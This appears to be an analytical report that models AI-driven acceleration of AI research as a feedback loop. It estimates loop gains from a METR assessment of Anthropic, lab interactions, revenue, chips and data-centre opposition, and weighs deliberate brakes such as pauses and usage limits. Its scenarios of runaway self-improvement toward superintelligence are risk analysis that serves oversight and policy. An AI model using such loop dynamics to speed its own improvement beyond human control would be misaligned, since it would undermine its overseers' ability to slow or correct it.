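It is also unclear how much judgment AI progress requires. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as the training speed of a small language model, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development consists of such work. If most of it does, agents' failures on open-ended questions slow the loop only a little, but if the largest gains come from choosing new directions, as they did with the Transformer, those failures affect most of the potential gain.

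Amdahl's law implies that once AI works fast enough, better judgment that let it take over decisions from people would speed up research more than further gains in its speed. In the hundred-day project, suppose that AI already does its 90 days of work a hundred times faster. Increasing that to a thousand times would raise the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. Cutting human judgment from ten days to one, with AI doing the other nine days' work at the same hundredfold speed, would raise it to about 50. The laboratory would probably run short of chips for experiments before reaching that speed-up.

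## Money, chips and rival laboratories as further loops

In an earlier example, feedback with a loop gain of 0.6 turned one doubling of algorithmic efficiency a year into two and a half. In that example, growth in chips came from outside the loop. But AI companies buy chips with revenue and investment that their models bring in, so AI progress causes some of that growth. Feedback that would fade in software alone could therefore persist when the loop includes chip purchases.

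Money is one of several ways a better model can speed up research outside the team that built it. Chip companies can use the model to design better chips, and robots might eventually build chip factories. Rival laboratories can learn from the model or buy access to it.

### Two laboratories

Burtsev extends the equation for a lead to cover several laboratories. Each still finds its own research getting harder, but part of its boost from AI now comes from the others. Laboratories read one another's papers, reuse software, hire from the same pool of people and sometimes use the same models.

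Suppose two laboratories each have an internal loop gain of 0.7 and a further gain of 0.4 from the other's lead.

| | Lead at laboratory 1 | Lead at laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on laboratory 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Effect on laboratory 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If a discovery puts laboratory 1 10 points ahead of its expected path, one trip round the loop leaves laboratory 1 7 points ahead and laboratory 2 4 points ahead of their expected paths. These leads become 6.5 and 5.6 points after the second trip, and 6.8 and 6.5 after the third. Their combined lead grows from 10 points to 11, 12.1 and 13.3, although either laboratory alone would lose 30 percent of its lead on each trip. The laboratory that made the discovery soon loses most of its advantage over the other, as the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 3, 0.9 and 0.3.

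The table of gains is a matrix, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which certain patterns of leads grow or shrink while keeping their proportions. Equal leads at both laboratories return 1.1 times as large, while a lead at one and an equal shortfall at the other return 0.3 times as large. Every starting position is a mixture of these two patterns, so the larger eigenvalue, 1.1, replaces the single loop gain R in determining whether leads eventually grow.

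Burtsev proves that this threshold holds for laboratories that affect each other without delay. It also holds in the symmetrical example if every effect has the same delay, because the shared lead then follows the earlier delay equation with R = 1.1.

Help between two laboratories raises their joint gain only if it flows in both directions. If each has an internal gain of 0.7, the joint gain is 0.7 plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. If laboratory 2 receives 0.4 but gives back only 0.1, the joint gain is 0.9. If it gives back nothing, the joint gain is 0.7, however much it receives. Adding a third laboratory, with all three exchanging 0.4 with one another, would raise the joint gain to 1.5, but only if its work didn't duplicate theirs, and competing laboratories often pursue the same ideas.

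A company that measured only its internal loop would find a gain of 0.7 and conclude that its research was stable. It would count its rival's help as an outside input, even though its own earlier discoveries had caused some of it.

Burtsev simulates three such networks, starting from the earlier scenario with a gain of 3. In the closed network, the leading laboratory is exactly at the threshold, the other two are below it, and the laboratories exchange little. In the open network, all three are below the threshold alone but exchange a lot. In the global competition, each national bloc is below the threshold alone, and uneven exchange between them raises the joint gain to about 1.15. Research effort is relative to the single-laboratory scenario, and the times are for the first laboratory or bloc to get there.

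| Scenario | Research effort | Delay in years | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single laboratory | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open network | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

The open network crosses from AGI to ASI in less than half the time the closed one takes, despite having less research effort and a longer delay. The difference must therefore come from the gains within and between the laboratories, which Burtsev chose for illustration. The simulation shows that strong exchange could matter more than extra effort, but it doesn't measure how strong the exchange is between real AI companies.

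### Revenue that buys compute

Cunningham and colleagues add money to their model of the research loop. More capable AI raises revenue, and revenue buys data and all three kinds of compute. Progress then accelerates by itself if three gains add up to more than 1: the gain of the software loop, the gain from spending revenue on training compute and data, and the gain from spending it on compute for research. In symbols,

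R + m(u + w) + mq(y + z)/h > 1

R is the software loop gain and h is research hardening, as before. The other letters are elasticities. The values below continue the invented example with R = 0.6 and h = 0.5.

| Symbol | A one percent rise in | raises | by |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | capability | revenue | 0.1% |
| q | algorithmic efficiency | capability | 2% |
| u | training compute | capability | 2% |
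| w | data | capability | 0% |
| y | experiment compute | speed of discovery | 0.3% |
| z | inference compute for research | speed of discovery | 0.2% |

Training compute adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and compute for research adds 0.1 × 2 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.2. With the software loop's 0.6, the total is 1. A fairly weak response from revenue is therefore enough to bring a software loop from well below the threshold up to it.

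The condition comes from a matrix like the one for two laboratories. In this example all three kinds of compute grow together, so the matrix needs only two rows.

| | 1% more algorithmic efficiency | 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of discovery | 0.8% faster | 0.8% faster |
| Speed at which compute grows | 0.2% faster | 0.2% faster |

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 4 percent and compute by 1 percent. Discovery then speeds up by 4 × 0.8 + 0.8 = 4 percent, and the growth of compute speeds up by 4 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 1 percent. Each speeds up by the same percentage as the quantity it adds to, so both percentage growth rates stay the same. The largest eigenvalue is 1, the threshold. If m were 0.2, the eigenvalue would be 1.2 and the three-part sum 1.4. The two numbers differ away from the threshold but are always on the same side of it.

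This form of the condition assumes that one percent more revenue makes compute and data accumulate one percent faster, and that the training and data loop is below 1 on its own. If that loop exceeded 1, progress would accelerate even without better algorithms, because revenue from each model would fund a sufficiently larger training run.

A rough calculation suggests that money could matter a good deal for a single company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. If better models caused all the revenue growth, one percent more effective compute would raise revenue by ln(3)/ln(10), or 0.48 percent. The example uses 0.2 percent, and raising that to 0.48 would bring its total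 to almost 1.6.

That estimate is probably too high, because revenue would keep growing for a while as customers adopted existing models, even if the models stopped improving. It also applies only to companies that can buy more chips without raising the price of chips. When every AI company's revenue doubles, the companies bid up the price of the same chips unless factories make more.

The response in the economy as a whole has so far been much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

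### Growth across the economy

The general theory by Davidson and colleagues covers many areas of research. In each, ideas get harder to find, as in the Jones equation. But discoveries and automation in one area make research in others more productive, as when better software speeds up chip design. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

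In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Output in the equations becomes infinite, a result called a singularity, within six years. Those six years would start only once AI reached these levels of automation, and people still do much of the software research. Automating 5 percent of other work can matter if the software loop's gain is already near the threshold of 1. If that gain were 0.96, for instance, the other loops would have to add only slightly more than 0.04.

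Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how quickly that might have to be. If the human part of research starts at a tenth and halves every year, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to 20-fold after one year and 40-fold after two. Progress can keep accelerating, but its speed is finite at every date. Under this strict form of bottleneck, a singularity requires the human part to disappear by some date. Someone who expects a few tasks to need people for decades could accept the rest of the theory and still reject the singularity.

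### Chips that AI designs and builds

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill split the hardware feedback loop into two. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines for manufacturing them). In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining materials to running the factories.

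They estimate how likely each loop is to produce accelerating progress once AI does all the work in it. The last column gives their estimate of how far each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance alone | Chance combined with the faster loops | Room for tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 50% | 12 |
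| Chip technology | Many months to make enough new chips | 65% | 75% | 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% | 5 |

These probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the chance of acceleration in practice is lower.

Forethought explains the estimates using r, the number of times output doubles when research inputs double. For chip technology, r has been about 5 when the inputs include everything spent on hardware research. Forethought multiplies this by 0.6 to count only human thinking, which gives 3. It then doubles that to 6, because better chips can support more capable AI researchers as well as more of them. The easiest improvements will run out, so it cuts this to about 4, with a further unspecified reduction because some experts think current chip designs are nearing their limits. That is still well above 1. The probability of only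 65 percent implies considerable doubt about these adjustments.

The argument is simpler for chip production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so r is 1 even if the robots never improve, and any improvement raises r. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although Forethought notes that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. The argument is strong once machines can do every step, but if people still had to install the most delicate equipment, twice as many robots wouldn't build twice as many factories.

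Forethought adds the values of r for the different loops, so the combination can pass the threshold even if no loop does so alone. If the three chances in the table were independent, there would be a 96.5 percent chance that at least one loop passes. The combined estimate is only 90 percent, which makes sense if the loops tend to fail together. For example, if extra compute does little to make AI more intelligent, both hardware loops are weak.

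Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can collect data on their own work and test software without building anything physical. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on skills that specialists pass on in person. In one of their scenarios, a burst of software progress fades after about a thousandfold gain, and slower accelerations follow later through chip technology and production. Progress would then pause after the software burst, for a time that depended mostly on hardware.

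### A fast loop and a slow one

Slow loops count fully towards the threshold, however long they take. Suppose a lead returns through software with gain R₁ after a delay τ₁, and through hardware with gain R₂ after a delay τ₂. Extending Burtsev's delay equation gives

λ + vh = vh × (R₁e^(−λτ₁) + R₂e^(−λτ₂))

where λ is the growth rate of the lead. As with a single loop, the delays drop out at the threshold, which is now R₁ + R₂ = 1.

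Once the sum exceeds 1, the delays affect how fast a lead grows. With a software gain of 0.9 that takes half a year, a hardware gain of 0.3 that takes three years, and vh = 2 as before, a lead eventually doubles about every six years. If the hardware gain also took half a year, the doubling time would be less than four years.

For the first three years, only software would feed anything back. It would go round the loop six times before hardware made its first contribution, but with a gain of 0.9 it couldn't raise a lead above its starting size. A laboratory that studied the effects of a discovery for two years would therefore see a stable loop and wrongly conclude that the whole system was stable.

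The delay in the money loop has no comparable estimate. Investors can shorten it by paying for chips before a model earns anything. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' budgets come mostly from outside investment and depend more on expectations than on current revenue. A promising model can therefore bring in money within months, but the data centre it pays for still takes time to build.

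### Limits on money, power and building sites

If a new model disappoints investors, a company's budget could shrink even while its revenue is still growing. The loop would then amplify the setback, just as it amplifies a success.

Even if investors stay confident, budgets can't triple every year for long. A company that spent $20 billion this year would have to spend almost $4.9 trillion five years from now, more than the annual output of all but a few countries. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI investment might "run out of GDP". As spending approached such a limit, better models would bring in less extra money and m would fall towards zero. The limit would rise if AI made the whole economy grow faster, which is the economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' model. However, there is little sign of this yet in the survey of executives.

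Electricity and building sites may run short sooner. Data centres compete with other users for both, so AI's expansion provokes opposition that slows further expansion, which is a negative feedback loop. In *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, Greenwood (2026) lists electricity and water use, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure among communities' concerns. A draft law in Memphis, for example, refers to unusually high electricity demand and to the extra substations and backup generators that large sites may need.

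Local opposition has already stopped many data center projects in the United States. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, and of $85 billion worth over three years. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a figure of $130 billion for that quarter, but it includes delayed projects. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that cancellations doubled in the third quarter and halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment. These totals count different things, so they don't form a single trend.

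Local governments have also begun to act before developers propose anything. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes these advance restrictions from Alaska to Florida, and New York has announced a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. Voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans in November's midterm elections, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). Greenwood cites a count by the election site Ballotpedia in which 46 of the 47 local measures decided by then favoured tighter controls.

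A cancelled project doesn't necessarily mean less compute, because the developer may build elsewhere. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states, to be well placed to expand rapidly.

Where restrictions do hold, they lower the gain of the money loop, because extra revenue buys fewer working chips. Suppose that in the earlier example one percent more revenue made compute grow only half a percent faster. The two contributions from money would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 each, and the total from 1 to 0.8. The software loop's gain would stay at 0.6. By the same reasoning, a software loop with a gain above 1 on existing chips could keep accelerating even if nobody built another data centre, unless it ran short of compute for experiments.

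The effect is also delayed. Cancelling a data centre that is still in planning does not change how many chips are running until the date it would have opened. If that date is two years away, an AI company with a half-year feedback delay can complete its software loop four times before then.

The eventual effect on computing capacity may be modest too. If opposition cut annual growth in the world's AI computing capacity from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, capacity after two years would be about 6 times today's level instead of 11 times, and would reach 11 times about seven months late.

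## How strong the loop is now

How much these brakes matter depends on how strong the loop already is. If the loop gain is 0.3, it would have to more than triple to cross the threshold of 1, but if it is 0.95, a modest improvement in automated testing might be enough.

As earlier examples showed, we can't infer which case we are in from the speed of progress. Knowing how much AI speeds up research isn't enough either. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of research at two laboratories. At the first, the doubling came from a coding tool, and newer models add nothing to it. At the second, each new model adds another 30 percent. AI speeds up both equally today, but the first has a recursive gain of zero. To find the gain, we need to know how much the *next* improvement in AI will add to the pace of research.

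### A calibration from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by splitting the loop gain into three factors:

R = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

The *return to research* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one percent. If both have been growing steadily, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research effort combines staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by spending. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

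The last factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, one percent more training compute is associated with an ECI score about 0.065 points higher. On the exponential scale that Cunningham and colleagues use for capability, this is an increase of about 6.5 percent, so the factor is 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does.

These two factors set the threshold for the third. Adding one ECI point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, because 1/6.5 is 0.15. Problems are harder at that level, so with a return of 1, a laboratory needs 15 percent more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Progress accelerates if a model that is one point better adds more than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching to the newer model had made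 its research 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured how much research effort a point adds, but Cunningham and colleagues guess from two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. A fourfold gain compounded evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent per point.

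The loop gain is therefore 9/15, or about 0.6, and the gain margin is 15/9, or about 1.7. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

The return to research corresponds to the ratio λ/β from the Jones equation. Forethought's median for that ratio is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is close to this estimate. On these figures, full automation would raise R from 0.6 to between 1 and 1.2 if there were no shortage of experiment compute. That is too close to the threshold to tell whether R would end up above or below it.

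### How far off the estimate could be

The table changes one input at a time. It uses unrounded logarithms, so the first row differs slightly from the figures above.

| Assumption | Loop gain R | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| AI made staff twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Labour makes up only a third of research effort | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 | 2.1 |
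| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 | None |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 | None |

The fourfold gain is the easiest input to doubt. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. Staff surveys are also weak evidence in general. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that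 such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

Merged code is a more objective measure, and it gives a lower figure. The amount merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If coding is half of an engineer's job and combines with the other half as in the Cobb–Douglas function, the engineer becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. R would then be about 0.4. This estimate still counts every line of code as equally useful.

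Even if staff are four times as productive, research effort rises less than fourfold, because it also includes compute. The lowest value in the table comes from Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute makes up two thirds of the total.

Other inputs could be too low. Anson Ho's best guess for all software improvements together is tenfold growth in algorithmic efficiency, which alone would put R above 1. But counting the work of the outside experts who wrote some of the training data would lower the return again. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold lately, because companies run many more AI researchers.

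The last row is the most troubling. It gives an average over the 16 points gained since February 2025, but the loop's current strength depends on the latest point. Early coding agents probably added little per point, so if the fourfold total is right, recent models must have added more than 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the gain per point is likely rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

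They also describe a way to estimate the same factor without surveys. An older study of the trade-off between training and inference implies that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers of the previous quality. If a company spends its money where it helps most, one percent more AI researchers raises research effort by one percent times their share of the research budget. If that share is 10 percent, one point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, and R is between 0.1 and 0.2, the same range as Naam's estimate. By this method, R would reach the threshold only if AI researchers accounted for at least half of all research spending.

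This method also has problems. No company has published the share, the trade-off comes from a 2023 study of much weaker models, and a better model may solve problems that no number of older models could. Even so, two reasonable readings of the same theory give loop gains that differ by a factor of three to six, which shows how little anyone knew about the loop's strength in September.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

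The best evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

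The data covered models that Anthropic had never released, dated by when most employees could first use them. These models matter for a feedback loop because they do the research. Including them also changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7. With only the public models, one could still have argued that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace.

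METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as how to model the difficulty of tasks, give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these choices fit the data about equally well.

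Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, and its benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

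Taking the other evidence into account, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration is a subjective guess about October 2026. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another gave a plausible account of how AI contributed, saying that staff now try far more of the experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to code.

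*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding for loop gain, because most brakes would lower R through a growing bottleneck. It is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate.

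Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. In August, the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

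Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that work took up 26 percent of staff time before and none afterwards, then by Amdahl's law the speed-up would be at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. So if AI explains most of a twofold acceleration, much of its effect must come from helping people with the work they still lead. This fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

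### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Ajeya Cotra is a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment.

Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. Compute growth did not speed up, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and widens this to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

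Algorithmic progress in turn requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally in a Cobb–Douglas function, achieving the two- to threefold speedup through labour alone would take four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which keeps raising the labour required, so Cotra estimates roughly a tenfold increase, equivalent to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day.

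The result depends heavily on how much experiments limit research. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the required labour is 8 to 27 times as much, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Either AI has already made researchers far more productive, or experiments limit research less than that estimate implies, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

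Cotra notes that the tenfold figure fits the October estimate by Anthropic's staff, who put the uplift from their best internal model at about 12-fold. This agreement adds little support, because the 12-fold figure is the average of informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

The 12-fold figure doesn't change the September calibration much, either. At METR's pace, Anthropic's models might have gained another 12 points between Opus 4.8 in May and the internal model of October, for a total of 28. A 12-fold gain over 28 points is again 9 percent per point, so R would still be about 0.6. A larger reported gain doesn't by itself mean a higher loop gain, because the models have also advanced further.

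In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, read the evidence differently. Attributing 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to AI gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7-fold, and they infer that each ECI point has recently sped up software research by a larger factor than the points before it. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 percent in even their most aggressive model.

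Cotra extrapolates further, to a loop in which faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed up research again. What Cotra calls a "naive" continuation of the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. This requires each round of improvement to speed up research more than the harder problems that follow slow it down, and a single measurement of speed can't show that.

Full automation could come soon even if R is well below 1 today. All contributors to the AI Futures Project's update expect AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. One of their simplest methods extrapolates the recent pace without further acceleration and still gives a date by the end of 2027.

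### Does a doubled pace put the loop above the threshold?

A twofold speed-up can occur with a loop gain well below 1. If staff and chips keep growing steadily and the effect of feedback has settled, the earlier multiplier, 1/(1 − R), equals 2 when the loop gain R is 0.5. The ends of METR's range, speed-ups of 1.3 and 3, correspond to loop gains of 0.23 and 0.67.

However, the speed-up at Anthropic is recent, and a loop with a gain of 0.5 takes several years to approach its full effect. If AI's contribution went from almost nothing to 1.7-fold in about a year, the loop gain may be higher than the formula for a settled loop gives.

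How much higher depends on how quickly research gets harder. In the example below, algorithmic efficiency triples each year without AI's help, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and the return to research is 1. AI's help starts at zero and takes effect immediately. Each row gives the loop gain at which overall progress is 1.7 times as fast after one year.

| Research hardening h | Loop gain R | Pace after one year | Pace after two years | Pace in the long run |
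|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.3 | Infinite after about three years |

With the return fixed at 1, extra research effort speeds up progress less at first when hardening is low, but the benefit lasts longer. AI must therefore have added more effort to produce the same speed-up within a year. A feedback delay would raise the required loop gain in every row.

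The same measurement after one year thus fits a loop that has nearly finished accelerating, one that will accelerate a good deal more, and one above the threshold. A second year of measurements would distinguish them if nothing else changed. By then the fastest loop would be moving twice as fast as the slowest, which would leave little time to act on the result.

The example also assumes that AI caused the speed-up gradually, but a new method can cause a jump unrelated to feedback. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability and found that three had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Something similar could explain part of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and the more it explains, the less we can infer about the loop from the doubled pace.

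Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages and considers which of them the assessment supports. Davidson now considers the first step, from better models to more research labour, much stronger than before. The step from labour to total research effort also looks stronger, because progress sped up without matching growth in compute. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments would stop extra labour from making much difference. A shortage could still appear later, which Davidson always considered more plausible, or the best algorithms might work only at ever larger scales. The last step, from research effort to better models, gets slight support, since part of the recent progress seems to have come from easier discoveries such as those in reinforcement learning.

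Davidson points out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of that last step instead, because something made progress faster. Overall, Davidson sees strong evidence that full automation is closer but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, which "still could go either way".

That reading seems right. METR's result makes very low loop gains, such as 0.1, harder to defend, unless most of the speed-up came from something other than AI. A settled doubling that is 80 percent due to AI requires a loop gain above 0.4. But the assessment covers one company and well-specified tasks with easily graded answers, and agents have done much worse on open-ended research. The loop gain could be above 1 for benchmark performance and much lower for the judgment that research also needs.

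### Measurements that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could share without revealing their methods. Most of it would measure one of the three factors in their formula.

| Measurement | What it would show | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train each model since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency grows | Uncertain outside estimates |
| Yearly spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers | How fast research effort grows, and AI's share of it | Scattered figures on staff and chips, almost nothing on AI researchers |
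| Gains from new algorithms at several training scales | How much capability better algorithms add | Estimates that assume the gain is the same at every scale |
| Research output with a better model and a worse one | How much research effort each ECI point adds | Staff surveys |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to discovery | Anecdotes and a few benchmarks |

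The fourth measurement would help most. A company with a new model ready could give it to a random half of its research teams and leave the others with the old model for a few weeks. If the new model is three ECI points better, teams with access would get about 30 percent more done at the September estimate of 9 percent per point, and about 59 percent more at the threshold. A difference that large should be detectable, but teams vary a lot, so the company might need to repeat the trial over several releases.

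The trial would have to count improvements that make it into the successor model, because counts of code or experiments don't measure how much of that work carries over. A few weeks is also too short for teams to reorganise their work around a better model, so the result might be too low.

A company could repeat the trial with every release and plot the result against capability. If each point added 5 percent to research effort in one year, 9 percent in the next and 13 percent in the year after, the loop would be approaching the threshold, and the company could estimate when the loop might cross it. If the figure stayed level while models kept improving, the doubled pace would be less alarming than it looks.

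Some of the data already exists. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that METR saw but could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Companies could give such data to an outside group and publish only the resulting loop gain, with its margin of error. This would reveal much less about their methods than publishing the data itself.

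The cleanest test would hold staff and chips constant and track the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. If that rate fell, R would be below 1, and if it rose for longer than a single new method could explain, R would be above 1. No leading company has run this test, because all of them keep buying chips.

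## Deliberate brakes

Hard problems and shortages of chips, data or reviewers slow research, but people can also slow it deliberately. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and promised to wait before using new models for some research, while OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits that all developers would observe.

In control terms, a deliberate brake is negative feedback only if it tightens when progress gets too fast or safety work falls behind. A pause of fixed length doesn't respond to either. Anthropic's training delay is partly responsive. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend the delay if its safety and security work falls short by January.

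### What each brake acts on

The table shows the earlier example, with a loop gain of 1.5, a feedback delay of half a year and fast research (vh = 2), under several brakes. The third column gives Burtsev's upper limit on the growth of a lead, ln(R)/τ.

| Brake | Loop gain R | Maximum growth rate of a lead (per year) | Growth rate in the example (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
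| Stop all research once, for six weeks | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.43 after the restart |
| Wait 14 days in every cycle | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Wait 60 days in every cycle | 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Wait 90 days in every cycle | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Halve the speed of all research | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Let better models give only half their possible help | 0.75 | None, leads fade | −0.28 |

A complete stop delays every later milestone by the length of the stop and does not change the gain. In practice the delay would be slightly shorter, because chips keep arriving during the stop. If a company's chip supply grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, the company restarts after six weeks with about 15 percent more chips.

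A waiting period lengthens the feedback delay. Adding 14 days to a 180-day cycle lowers the maximum growth rate by about 7 percent, since 180/194 is 0.93. The actual rate falls by only about 4 percent in the example, because research speed and hardening also limit it. A waiting period adds less than its full length if staff would have had to wait for the model anyway. For example, if safety tests already take ten days, a 14-day rule adds only four days.

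Limits on how researchers use new models directly lower the recursive gain. If staff had to keep doing research with an old model, further improvements would add nothing to their productivity and the gain would be zero. Research would continue at the speed the old model supports, but any lead one developer had over another would shrink over time.

A cap on the compute a company may use for AI research mainly slows that research. It also weakens the money loop, because extra revenue can no longer buy more research compute. In the earlier example where money raised the total from 0.6 to 1, a cap on all training and research compute would bring the total back to 0.6.

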